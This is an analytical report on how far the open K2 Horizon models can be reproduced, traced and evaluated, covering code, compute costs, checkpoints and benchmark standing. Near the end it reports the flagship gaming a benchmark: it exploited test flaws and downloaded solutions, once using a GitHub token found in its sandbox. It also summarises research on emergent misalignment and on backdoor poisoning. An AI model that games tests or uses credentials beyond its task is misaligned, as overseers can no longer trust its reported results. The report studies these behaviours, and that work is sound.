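2. loading a checkpoint and continuing its training
3. training a new model with the same recipe until it performs about as well as the original
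4. training a new model whose parameters match the original's exactly

A single server is enough for most of the tests, whereas exact retraining is probably beyond even the K2 Team.

### The released code

All of these require code. The inventory in *K2-Horizon* lists the following repositories, grouped here by purpose:

| Purpose | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Preparing pre-training data | pretraining-data-toolkit, search360 |
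| Making data for later stages | PRism-curator, PRism-annotator and PRism-synthesis (pull requests), file-manipulation-pipeline (office files), task-factory (scientific tasks), LCQA (long documents), advisor (hints for a teacher model that is stuck) |
| Checking training examples | process_entry |
| Pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning | xllm, xattn, xbridges |
| Reinforcement learning | RL360 |
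| Merging the specialists | ISO-RAM |
| Evaluation | Eval360 |
| Running the models faster or on local computers | uno, llama.cpp |

xLLM spreads the training of one model over many graphics processors (GPUs). For the flagship, eight GPUs in one server split every layer between them, and many such groups each process part of the batch. When the context grew to 512k tokens, four groups shared each sequence. The K2 Team used xLLM for all six models, and it also converts checkpoints for use in other programs.

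RL360 mostly connects existing programs. Harbor runs the agents in their sandboxes, SGLang generates the model's text, Megatron-LM updates the parameters, and Miles collects the attempts and their scores. According to the K2 Team, the repository includes a reference recipe and the exact version of each component. The versions matter because updating one program could stop it from working with the others. The team ran its sandboxes on Amazon's cloud, so a laboratory with its own cluster would have to replace that part.

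process_entry checks every conversation used in mid-training and post-training. It rejects examples with calls to undeclared tools, endless loops, or stray text from the teacher model. In one example that passed an early version, an agent with a frozen terminal repeated the same useless action 819 times while writing new reasoning each time. The team caught it by checking whether the terminal's output ever changed. In another case, 9.2 percent of a batch of synthetic examples referred to a requested level of "oververbosity" that no one had requested. IFM published process_entry with its tests, so people who regenerate the missing data can apply the same final checks.

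The K2 Team promises to release every pipeline behind its data, but lists no repository for the ones that produced search, tool-use, browser and abstention tasks. It also doesn't list the program that submitted and restarted training jobs, or the monitor that triggered rollbacks. Some of this code may be inside the listed repositories.

It is too early to judge how well IFM will maintain the code. In September, IFM linked to its version of llama.cpp under the GitHub account MBZUAI-IFM, but the November inventory uses the account ifm-ai. The K2 Team has also set out design goals for a new reinforcement learning system. Anyone starting a long project should keep a copy of the exact versions they use.

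### Rerunning an evaluation

To repeat a test, a researcher needs the right weights, the questions, the evaluation program and its settings. IFM supplies the weights and the evaluation program, Eval360, and the K2 Team describes the settings for each benchmark in detail. For the flagship, IFM recommends high reasoning effort and a temperature of 1.0, so the model picks its words partly at random.

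The K2 Team notes that the 3.7B and 7B models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Humanity's Last Exam come from checkpoints saved after the final training stage, which was meant to reduce endless repetition. The other scores apparently come from earlier checkpoints, so someone who runs every test on the finished 7B may get slightly different results even if they do everything correctly.

Chance also matters, especially on small benchmarks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks in a single run, the standard deviation of its score between runs is at most

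√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The flagship solved 67.7 percent of the 129 tasks in MCPMark, a test of tool use, in one run. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between runs, though the true figure is probably lower because some tasks are so easy or hard that their results hardly vary. Still, the flagship's lead of 0.8 points over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could easily disappear in a rerun.

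Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off the random choice of words, does not remove all variation between runs. The SGLang deployment guide, which has the same title as the technical report, *K2-Horizon*, describes a test in which all six models answered the 1,319 GSM8K problems twice, at temperature zero and with the same random seed. For the 3.7B model, 54 answers hit the length limit in one run and 62 in the other. Tiny rounding differences probably changed a few words early in some answers, and the rest of those answers then diverged.

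The same guide shows that a faithful rerun can depend on obscure settings. In the 36B-A4B, the router that picks experts adds up its results in two parts. SGLang has to do the same to preserve the original rounding, but it can't detect this from the weights, so the user has to set an option. The guide also recommends different model revisions from those used in its tests.

Some scores depend on other companies' models. The K2 Team used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to grade the small models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.4 to grade an agent test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade professional tasks. If these companies withdraw the models, nobody can repeat the grading exactly. Tests of web research are also hard to repeat because websites change.

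The SGLang tests are useful evidence that the models run outside IFM's own software, but they cover only one easy benchmark. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, tried the 0.9B, 7B and 32B models on coding and multilingual tasks. Its *K2 Horizon Tested Locally* reports rough results and bugs. The trial was informal and used what MindStudio called an early checkpoint, so it can't confirm or refute the published scores.

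The models' own pages added little in the first days after launch. On the 7B's page, hanseungwook proposed a clearer explanation of tool-call formats in *Document tool_call_format API options*. The discussion page for IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-FP8* was empty.

Xing's claim holds up best for this kind of reproduction. Outsiders can repeat tests that have fixed questions and automatic grading, if they accept a difference of a few points on the smaller tests. They can only approximate the original conditions of tests that use a commercial grader or live websites.

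### Continuing from a checkpoint

Researchers can load any of the 380 checkpoints and train it further if they have xLLM or a similar program, suitable data, and enough memory. With the K2 Team's settings, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which includes the 12 in a complete training checkpoint and four for the gradient. The 3.7B therefore needs about 81 gigabytes and fits on one H200, the 141-gigabyte Nvidia GPU that the K2 Team used. The 7B needs two H200s, and the flagship needs 44, which takes six servers with eight GPUs each. These are minimums, because training also has to store intermediate results for each batch.

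A university group could run short experiments on the smaller models. Training the 7B for another 1,000 steps at the original batch size would take roughly 600 GPU-hours, or three days on one eight-GPU server. This could test how a different learning rate or data mix affects a model already trained on many trillions of tokens.

Continuing training exactly from a checkpoint is harder because IFM has probably not published the optimizer state, and the datasets do not record the order of the batches. For the flagship, the K2 Team discarded the optimizer state before the second phase of pre-training, so a researcher who starts from the end of the first phase doesn't need it. If that checkpoint is public, the researcher lacks only the order of the batches and perhaps the parameters' full four-byte precision.

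Xing is therefore right if "reproduce" means continuing the training from a checkpoint, but mostly wrong if it means repeating the rest of the original run. Continuing the training is enough for most research, since an experimenter can train two copies of the same checkpoint and compare them.

### Retraining to a similar result

Retraining a model from scratch is far more expensive. The number of operations again comes from the formula 6 × active parameters × training tokens. An H200 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision the K2 Team used for most of its calculations. Large training runs achieve only part of this, and the table assumes 40 percent:

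| Model | Pre-training operations | H200 GPU-hours | Days on 1,024 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.7 × 10²² | 19,000 | 0.8 |
| 3.7B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 350,000 | 14 |
| 36B-A4B | 6.1 × 10²³ | 430,000 | 18 |
| 7B | 9.1 × 10²³ | 640,000 | 26 |
| 375B-A23B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | 61 |
| 32B | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 million | 121 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, pre-training the 0.9B model would cost about $57,000, the flagship $4.5 million and the 32B $9 million. The 32B would cost twice as much as the flagship because it uses more parameters for each token and was trained on more text. In practice the gap may be smaller, since the flagship is a mixture-of-experts model and these tend to use GPUs less efficiently.

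These figures are low because the formula leaves out two kinds of work. One is predicting the next token from the whole vocabulary. vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide to running the flagship, gives 26.67 billion active parameters instead of 23.6 billion because it includes both vocabulary tables. Only the table for predicting tokens adds much computation, since reading a token is a simple lookup. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in attention. Together, the two omissions could raise the flagship's estimate by a fifth, to 1.8 million GPU-hours, and the 3.7B's by half, to about 520,000.

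Attention accounts for even more of the compute in mid-training. At a context of 512k tokens, it could take about eight times as many operations as the rest of the flagship model if every sequence were one long document. Most documents are shorter, so the actual number depends on how the team packed them together. The estimates also exclude rollbacks, failed jobs, and the small experiments the team used to choose its settings. An outsider can skip those experiments because the results are public.

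The K2 Team's table of its computing setup shows how it divided the work among GPUs, but not how many it used. Other published numbers allow a rough guess for fine-tuning. That stage used the same setup as the end of mid-training, in which each batch held 64 sequences and 32 GPUs shared a sequence, so it could have used at most 2,048 GPUs. Processing 330 billion tokens in 8.6 days at 40 percent efficiency would take about 160 to 1,500 GPUs, depending on document length. The team may have used a different number for pre-training.

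### Obstacles besides cost

The pre-trained versions of the four models that share a corpus are the best candidates for retraining. The K2 Team published the models' architecture, batch size, learning rate and other settings. About a tenth of the training text is hard to obtain, but replacing it with text of similar quality would probably have little effect on the overall results. Performance in Arabic would likely change more, because much of the missing text is in Arabic.

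The flagship is more complicated because its data mix changed after 7.05 trillion tokens. The K2 Team charts the mix for the second phase but not for the first. However, it chose the second so that the two together would match the other models' mix. For each kind of text, the share in the first phase should therefore be about

(15.10 × share in the other models' mix − 8.05 × share in the second phase) / 7.05

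The same charts leave out the 0.9B model, so the model that takes the least compute to retrain is not the best documented. The 0.9B also had an extra context-extension phase on separate data. Its first round of reinforcement learning in mathematics has no logged duration, because the team that ran the later stages received the result as a finished checkpoint.

Engineers also chose some of the rollbacks themselves. An outsider who wants a similar model needs the rule for when to intervene, rather than a list of these decisions to copy, because the new run will have spikes at different steps. The K2 Team gives exact thresholds for the automatic restarts but leaves the deeper rollbacks to engineers' judgment. A less experienced team could therefore lose more training progress than IFM did, or spend longer retrying a checkpoint that keeps failing.

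The later stages are much harder to repeat. Most of the mid-training and fine-tuning text would have to come from rerunning IFM's pipelines, with different output. Reinforcement learning adds further problems:

- The search specialist practised on the live web through two commercial services. The team saved web results in a cache, but lists no such cache among the published files.
- Some of the reasoning tasks came from outside vendors.
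- Language models graded many of the attempts and played the part of users, so a different version of a grader would reward different behaviour.
- Amazon's cloud hosted thousands of sandboxes at a time, and agents whose sandbox crashed dropped out of the training data.

The team's mistakes are also difficult to reproduce. At first, an access token in the sandboxes also gave agents access to the team's private GitHub repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. If someone reruns the training with this fault corrected, the agents may behave somewhat differently, presumably better.

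It is also unclear how closely a retrained model should match the original to count as a success. Two runs with the same recipe but different random starting parameters would not get identical scores, and the K2 Team trained each model only once. If a retrained 7B scored two points lower on MMLU, the cause could be missing data, a mistake in the code or chance. Training several small models with the same recipe would give some idea of the normal variation, though larger models might vary by a different amount.

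### A cheaper test

Researchers can test much of the recipe without finishing a run. In most training runs, the learning rate falls on a schedule that depends on the planned length, so a shorter run differs from the start. For the four models that share a corpus, the K2 Team kept the rate constant after the first 3,000 steps. Researchers could therefore compare the first 55,000 steps of a new 3.7B model directly with the same steps of the original.

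Reproducing 5 percent of the run, or 1.1 trillion tokens, would take about 17,000 GPU-hours by the simple formula and perhaps 26,000 with the extra work included. Researchers could compare their loss with IFM's log at every step and test their model against the nearest public checkpoint. If they assembled the data in the right proportions, the two loss curves should nearly coincide. A steady gap would suggest a difference in the data or code, while a sudden one would more likely come from a spike or a fault.

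The test would be a good check on whether the published code, settings and data belong together, at a small fraction of the cost of training a full model. Matching curves would not prove that the rest of the run would go equally well, since spikes continued until late in training.

Outside groups have hardly had time to fully retrain one of the larger models. The technical report came out in November 2026, and pre-training even the 3.7B would take a month on about 500 H200s. The 0.9B would take 12 days on 64 H200s, so it could be the first to be retrained, despite its weaker documentation.

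Xing's claim is plausible but untested for the pre-trained models. It is too strong for the finished flagship model, because so much of that model's ability as an agent came from unpublished data and from training in environments that outsiders can only partly rebuild. A well-funded team could use the recipe to train a comparable model, but would have to make many choices of its own.

### Retraining to identical parameters

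An exact copy would require the same random starting parameters, the same batches in the same order, and the same rollbacks. It would also require the computers to round every number in the same way, which is harder than it sounds. For example, in bfloat16, where neighbouring values near 256 are two apart,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first sum, each 1 is too small to change the rounded total. In the second, the computer adds the two 1s together before rounding the result. GPUs add up many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the number of GPUs, the software version and sometimes the timing. The K2 Team used a more precise format to combine gradients across GPUs, which makes rounding errors smaller but does not remove them.

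A tiny difference in one step changes the parameters slightly, which changes the next gradient, and so on for up to 1.1 million steps. The reproduced model would probably end up with similar abilities to the original but different parameters. Even the K2 Team's replays near step 199,500 of the flagship's run did not all give the same result.

Developers can force GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, which usually slows them down. But they have to do this during the original run, and *K2-Horizon* describes no such setting for xLLM.

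Reinforcement learning is even less repeatable. For the agentic specialists, the K2 Team let the model keep working on tasks while another group of GPUs updated its parameters. Attempts entered the next batch as they finished, so a slow website or a busy server could change what the model learned from. An update could also arrive in the middle of a task, so that an older version of the model wrote the beginning of the attempt and a newer one wrote the rest. The team dropped any attempt that was partly written by a version more than five updates old. To reproduce the result exactly, someone would need a record of every attempt and the order in which they arrived.

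In this strictest sense Xing's claim is false, although Xing probably did not mean it this way. Exact retraining would be useful mainly for auditing, because a matching copy would prove that IFM had trained the model on the published data and nothing else. Without one, auditors can still retrain parts of a run and check whether the loss agrees with the logs, but this check could easily miss a small amount of undisclosed data.

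## Tracing a model's behaviour to its data or training stage

Anyone with a model's final weights can measure how it behaves, but can rarely tell from the weights where a behaviour came from. If a K2 Horizon model told users that OpenAI had made it, a developer trying to fix this would want to know which training documents taught it to say so, and at which stage of training it started. The example is realistic because many of the models that wrote K2 Horizon's agent data call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, and the K2 Team had to filter such text out. The developer would need the training data to find the documents, and checkpoints to find the stage. On its model card for the 7B, IFM says it released the checkpoints so that people can study how the model changes across training.

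### The methods and their limits

The simplest method is to search the training text for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo models. The tool finds the longest runs of tokens in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows documents that contain them. A sorted index of every position in the corpus lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds.

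IFM's inventory includes no searchable index of K2 Horizon's training data. The software behind OLMoTrace needs about seven bytes per token, so an index of the roughly 10 trillion published tokens would take about 70 terabytes, though newer designs need less space. Search also misses paraphrases and doesn't help much with behaviours that have no characteristic wording, such as giving up too early. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the model might have written the same words without it.

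Influence estimates try to measure the cause. One version uses the gradients at a checkpoint. If a model takes a small training step on document d, its loss on a chosen answer a changes by about

−(learning rate) × (g_d · g_a)

Here g_d and g_a are the gradients of the two losses, and the dot means multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding up the results. A positive product means that training on the document makes the answer more likely. Researchers can calculate this product at several checkpoints and rank the documents by their totals.

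The formula is only approximate for K2 Horizon, because AdamW rescales the gradients. It also works badly for facts that occur in thousands of documents, since removing any one document would change almost nothing. Calculating a document's gradient takes as much computation as training on it, so scoring the whole corpus at a single checkpoint would take about as much as repeating pre-training. Researchers therefore shortlist documents first or use a smaller corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) scored a corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its influence estimates were better than keyword search at finding passages that changed the model's answer but worse at finding passages that stated the fact, and these were often different passages.

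Training the same model with and without the suspected data gives the best evidence. This is expensive, so researchers usually do it with small models, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. In the K2 Team's experiments with data mixes, the best mix for a 1.5B model was predicted to be the worst for larger models.

Testing successive checkpoints takes much less compute and can show when a behaviour appeared, but several things usually changed at the same time, especially between training stages. The most convincing explanations combine a change in behaviour between checkpoints with a matching peculiarity in the training data.

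### The agent that looked for /workspace

The clearest case in *K2-Horizon* concerns the 2.3 million coding trajectories that the K2 Team made from pull requests. The team varied the wording of the tasks, the number of hints and the instructions to the agent, but in every sandbox the project was in a folder called /workspace.

The model learned the location along with the work. When the team tested it on projects stored elsewhere, it kept looking for /workspace. On tasks that did not state the folder, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40 percent. (It is unclear whether this means 40 percentage points or two fifths of the original rate.)

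Training loss could not have revealed this fault. In the training data, /workspace was always the right folder, so a model that assumed the folder was /workspace made better predictions than one that checked. Any test that used the same sandboxes would not have exposed the problem either.

The evidence for the cause is strong because the agent kept returning to the one folder that all the trajectories had in common. An agent that was simply bad at finding files would look in many wrong places.

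From the fourth mid-training stage on, the team used a version of the trajectories with different folders and an added turn in which the agent checks where it is. These changes probably helped, but *K2-Horizon* gives no pass rate after them, and the fourth stage may have improved the model in other ways.

Outsiders can measure the effect with the checkpoints from the ends of the third and fourth stages. They would run each checkpoint on the same tasks twice, once with the project in /workspace and once with it in another folder, without telling the model where the project is. If the third-stage model passed 30 percent of tasks in /workspace and 18 percent elsewhere, and the fourth-stage model passed 36 and 35 percent, the gap would have shrunk from 12 points to 1. A general improvement would raise both scores without closing the gap.

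Outsiders could not have found the cause with a text search, because IFM has not published the trajectories. But they could have noticed the habit, run the released pipeline and seen that every project ended up in the same folder. To confirm the cause, they could train two copies of the 7B on about 33,000 regenerated trajectories, or a billion tokens, with a fixed folder for one copy and varied folders for the other. By the usual formula, each copy would take about 30 GPU-hours, plus the extra compute for attention over long trajectories.

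### Invented tool calls

The K2 Team also traced the model's invented tool calls to malformed examples in early mid-training. The data had 13.8 million examples with tools and 747,000 different tool definitions, too many to inspect by hand, so the team added automatic checks. For some sources, the checks allow a bad call if the environment returned an error and the agent then recovered, because the model can learn from such recoveries.

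Cleaner data did not solve the problem completely. At the start of reinforcement learning, 32.2 percent of the knowledge-work specialist's attempts and 28.6 percent of the search specialist's contained at least one call that was malformed or named a nonexistent tool. These rates fell to 0.1 and 0.7 percent respectively, with almost all of the improvement in the first 20 to 30 steps.

The tool-use specialist, by contrast, made only 81 malformed calls out of 4.74 million. The K2 Team explains that this specialist's interface followed a fixed schema, which the model already handled correctly. For search and knowledge work, the team had deliberately varied the names of tools and their arguments between tasks, so a model that relied on familiar names would make mistakes. This variation could explain much of the difference, but the team did not test its effect separately.

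Penalties for bad calls also affect how to read the training logs. During reinforcement learning, the knowledge-work specialist's score on its tasks rose by 11 points, but its score after penalties, which the algorithm optimised, rose by 21.3, from 58.9 to 80.2. About half of that larger gain came from avoiding penalties, so someone who looked only at the score after penalties would overestimate how much the model had improved at the work.

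Some apparent model faults come from the code that builds the prompt, not from the data or training. In one test, the model sometimes gave an airline-booking tool an argument called `date_of_birth` when the tool required `dob`. The program that converted tool descriptions into text had left out the list of accepted fields, so the correct name was missing from the prompt. Fixing this bug raised accuracy on a test of single tool calls from 74.65 to 76.98 percent without retraining. Reading the exact prompt can reveal such bugs before anyone searches the corpus for the source of a mistake.

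### Repetitive loops in the small models

The K2 Team attributes the endless repetition in long outputs from the 3.7B and 7B models to their extensive training on long tasks. To stop the repetition, the team added a short final stage that used Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO).

Samuel Paech and colleagues introduced FTPO in *Antislop* (2025) to remove phrases that models overuse. FTPO trains a model at the single position where an unwanted pattern begins, whereas most preference training compares two complete answers. Each training example labels the token that continues the pattern as rejected and one or more alternatives as preferred. Training then makes the preferred tokens more likely relative to the rejected one. For example, if a model has already written "Let me check the file again." three times, the rejected token would be the "Let" that begins a fourth repetition. The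 K2 Team took its examples from the models' own looping outputs.

According to *K2-Horizon*, this removed nearly all runaway outputs and barely changed scores on standard benchmarks, with the largest improvements on agent tasks. The paper does not report how often the models looped before and after. The 7B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 39.1 on IFM's September card and 44.6 in November, after the extra stage. This gain cannot all be credited to FTPO because the test settings may have differed. The technical report also gives a score of 39.1 for a test with a much shorter context. The 7B's SWE-bench Verified score also rose, from 70.6 to 72.4, but the K2 Team does not list it among the scores from the later checkpoint.

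The suspected cause, training on long tasks, is also untested. If it made the models loop, the rate of looping should rise during the stages that contain such tasks. Loops in the training data could also have contributed, because the teacher models sometimes looped too. Researchers could count loops at successive checkpoints, including those just before and after FTPO, using the same prompts and length limit.

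When the K2 Team applied its recipe for reinforcement learning in mathematics to a later mid-training checkpoint of the 0.9B model, the model's outputs lost their variety, a failure called entropy collapse, and its performance fell. The team got around this by alternating between mathematics and programming. A recipe that works from one checkpoint can fail from another, which is easy to miss when a developer releases only the finished model.

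### How the flagship learned to use a terminal

*K2-Horizon* has one proper study of behaviour across training stages. It tracks the flagship model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Terminus-2, a program that connects the model to a live command line. Commands can take a long time or hang, so the model has to decide whether to wait or intervene. It must also write its commands in a set format, or Terminus-2 rejects the response and prompts the model again. The reinforcement learning did not include tasks related to this benchmark.

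| Measure | End of mid-training | Merged model after reinforcement learning | End of first fine-tuning phase | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | not given | 70.2% |
| Attempts with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Turns in loops that exactly repeat the previous commands | 61.8% | 0.3% | not given | not given |
| Rejected responses per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

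An interrupt loop is a run of at least five turns in which the model keeps trying to stop a program or leave it. At the end of mid-training, the model often repeated the same commands exactly, and in 57 attempts it repeated whole blocks of reasoning word for word, up to 76 times in a row. After reinforcement learning, the verbatim repetition was nearly gone, but the model got into loops almost as often as before and varied what it did inside them. The loops disappeared during fine-tuning.

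The model learned to wait instead. At the end of mid-training, waits made up less than 5 percent of the commands it repeated. That share rose to about half after reinforcement learning and to nearly all in the released model.

The K2 Team compared this with the training data. The fine-tuning data included examples recorded with Terminus-2, in which the agent waited in 70.1 percent of the turns that followed unchanged terminal output. The terminal data from the last mid-training stage had 446 such turns, and the agent waited in none of them. The change in data is a good explanation of the final habit, because the behaviour changed with it, but it is incomplete because waiting had already become much more common during reinforcement learning, when the model saw no Terminus-2 examples.

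The pass rate rose 24 points during fine-tuning, but the model also became much better at following this terminal program's format, and some of the gain may have come from that rather than from greater skill. Running the merged and released models with a different terminal program would help separate the two. The released model also averages 24.9 turns, compared with 43.6 for the mid-training checkpoint, and spends more of its file operations on reading, but the K2 Team does not report at which stage these changes happened.

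### Learning to decline a question

Other results in *K2-Horizon* make it possible to trace a behaviour that matters more for safety, namely whether the model admits that it does not know something. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it avoids giving a wrong answer to the rest. Combining these two figures gives the approximate results per 100 questions:

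| Flagship checkpoint | Correct | Declined or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of mid-training | 24 | 12 | 65 |
| Specialist in instructions and declining | 24 | 16 | 60 |
| Merged model | 25 | 26 | 49 |
| Released model | 23 | 58 | 19 |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) The model's knowledge hardly changed, but the number of wrong answers fell by more than two thirds. Most of the drop came during fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning trained one specialist specifically to decline to answer.

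The reward may explain why that specialist improved so little. On a question with a known answer, it earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining. Guessing therefore had a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model had more than a 25 percent chance of being right. Declining earned the full reward only on questions that the team had marked as unanswerable.

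The K2 Team's pipeline for this kind of data was stricter. It generated four answers per question and kept only those that were fully correct or declined to answer. It also used the prompt from AA-Omniscience itself. The paper does not state outright that this data was part of fine-tuning. If it was, the released model may have learned to be cautious mainly when given that prompt. Asking the same questions with a differently worded prompt would show how cautious the model is without it.

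Results from the 32B and 36B-A4B support the view that fine-tuning was responsible. Neither model had reinforcement learning, yet both avoided a wrong answer on about 69 percent of the questions they did not get right, close to the flagship's 75 percent. Merging alone also made the flagship decline more often than the specialist trained to do so. Merging only performs arithmetic on parameters and uses no training documents, so data attribution cannot explain such a change without also tracking the parameters.

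The safety evaluation in *K2-Horizon* has no comparison of this kind. It compares only finished models, by size and with K2-V2. The K2 Team argues that weaknesses shared by all sizes come from the training recipe, not from scale, but "the recipe" includes every dataset and stage. The 32B's results narrow this down slightly. It gave no usable help in 59.1 percent of harmful agent tasks, about the same as the flagship's 58.3 percent, so reinforcement learning is probably not needed to produce the weakness. This is uncertain, because the 32B was also worse at harmless tasks and may sometimes have failed to help because it couldn't do the work.

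### Alignment research on open training runs

Alignment researchers have used open data and checkpoints mainly to study what makes a model misbehave and whether developers can prevent it during training. The strongest results come from controlled training runs, which are often smaller than K2 Horizon's.

Several of these studies filtered or added pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing texts about dangerous biology would keep a model from learning it. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering is therefore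 a weaker safeguard when a model works as an agent with a search tool, which is one of the uses K2 Horizon was built for.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of a similar size with extra documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Extra examples of bad behaviour led the models to make misaligned choices more often, while extra examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of such choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Tests of a finished model can therefore fail to show that a tendency began in pre-training.

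Misalignment can also appear suddenly during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in small open-weight models and saved checkpoints during training (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In one experiment, the direction of the change to the parameters turned sharply within a short stretch of training, and misaligned behaviour emerged around the same time. With checkpoints thousands of steps apart, the researchers could easily have missed this.

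Few studies have traced an unplanned fault in a released model back to its data. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did so for Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, which was more likely to comply with a dangerous request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activations with those for individual training examples to rank the preference data that might be responsible. Retraining without the top-ranked examples reduced the behaviour by 63 percent. This required Ai2's actual post-training data, so nobody could do the same for K2 Horizon's flagship with the pipelines alone.

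Research on memorization and data poisoning also depends on knowing what a model was trained on. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages such as invented biographies into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Whether a model memorized a passage depended on how often it occurred relative to the size of the corpus, and models tended to forget passages that appeared only early in training. Poisoning seems to depend less on relative frequency. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed only about 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They ran some further experiments by continuing training from Pythia's checkpoints.

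### What K2 Horizon adds

K2 Horizon is much larger than the models above and was trained extensively as an agent. Researchers can compare its checkpoints from the specialists, the merge and fine-tuning to investigate which step introduced or removed a behaviour, and they can use the logs to see what each specialist was rewarded for. OLMo 3 is better for finding the post-training examples responsible for a behaviour, because Ai2 published them.

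As with training dynamics, no outside study of alignment or data attribution appears to have used K2 Horizon by early December 2026.

Cheating on tests would be a good subject for a first study. The K2 Team used another model to review the released flagship's 500 successful attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It flagged 24 of them as exploiting leaked information or a flaw in the test instead of solving the task as intended. In four cases the agent downloaded the benchmark's solution, once after finding a GitHub access token in the sandbox.

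This resembles a mistake the team made during reinforcement learning, when a GitHub token in the sandboxes gave agents access to solutions in the team's private repositories. The model might have learned to search for such solutions there. But *K2-Horizon* does not draw this connection or say which training runs had the token, and the model could equally have learned this elsewhere.

All 24 cases came from ten tasks, which the flagship attempted 80 times in total, so it cheated successfully in about 30 percent of those attempts. To find out whether the leaked token caused this, researchers could run the same tasks on the final mid-training checkpoint, each specialist, the merged model and the released one. They should also count failed attempts to cheat, because the earlier models are less capable. If the mid-training model already searches for solutions as often as the released one, the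 leaked token is probably not the cause. If the searching first appears in a specialist that trained in the affected sandboxes, the token is a much more likely cause, and the team could test this by repeating that specialist's training without the leak.

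## Whether full release costs performance or adds risk

Xing also hoped the release would convince people who make or influence policy that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", according to The Express Tribune. One model that is both open and competitive would be enough to prove the literal claim. But the people Xing hoped to convince also need to know whether other developers could publish as much without falling behind, and whether doing so would help people who want to misuse AI.

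### How much of the performance came from published material

By November the release was open by most definitions, but it lacked the text used in mid-training and fine-tuning, the stages that gave the flagship much of its standing. The flagship's pass rate on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 24 points during fine-tuning alone.

Publishing data after training can't lower a model's scores, but promising beforehand to publish all of it could, because the developer would have to leave out text that it may train on but not redistribute. The K2 Team did not accept that restriction. It trained partly on ClueWeb, for example, and IFM allowed in its announcement for publishing recipes in place of data. K2 Horizon is therefore evidence that a developer can publish its code, many checkpoints and most of its own pre-training data and still produce a strong model. It does not test the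 stricter policy of training only on data the developer can publish.

### Standing on an independent index

The best outside evidence on performance comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The flagship scored 47 at launch, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis's post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

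The tests change often, so one should compare only scores from the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to version 4.1.1 on 6 August, and replaced it the day after K2 Horizon came out. All the scores below except Kimi K3's date from that period:

| Model | Weights | Total parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | not public | 62 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 2,800 | 57 |
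| GLM-5.2 | Open | 753 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 1,700 | 53 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 27 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | not public | 52 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | Open | 375 | 47 |

Only two models, both from Anthropic, scored higher than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Kimi K3's score, from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, is slightly older than the others. Version 4.1.1 raised no score by more than 2.7 points and left the same models at the top, so Kimi K3 would almost certainly still be well ahead of K2 Horizon.

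A jump of 30 points is large, but at least four open-weight models were ahead of K2 Horizon's flagship when it came out. The least favorable comparison is with Qwen3.8 27B, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called "truly astonishing" for its size. It has a fourteenth as many parameters as the flagship, so it fits on much cheaper hardware, though it uses slightly more parameters for each token.

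By late October, Artificial Analysis' page for the model, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, gave it a score of only 31. The lower score reflected changes to the index rather than a worse model. The company had introduced two new versions of the index within four days of the launch, and the second dropped a banking test on which K2 Horizon was relatively strong, as the company's *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. On the model's page, the median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 18, so the flagship still did well for its size class, although that class may include much older models.

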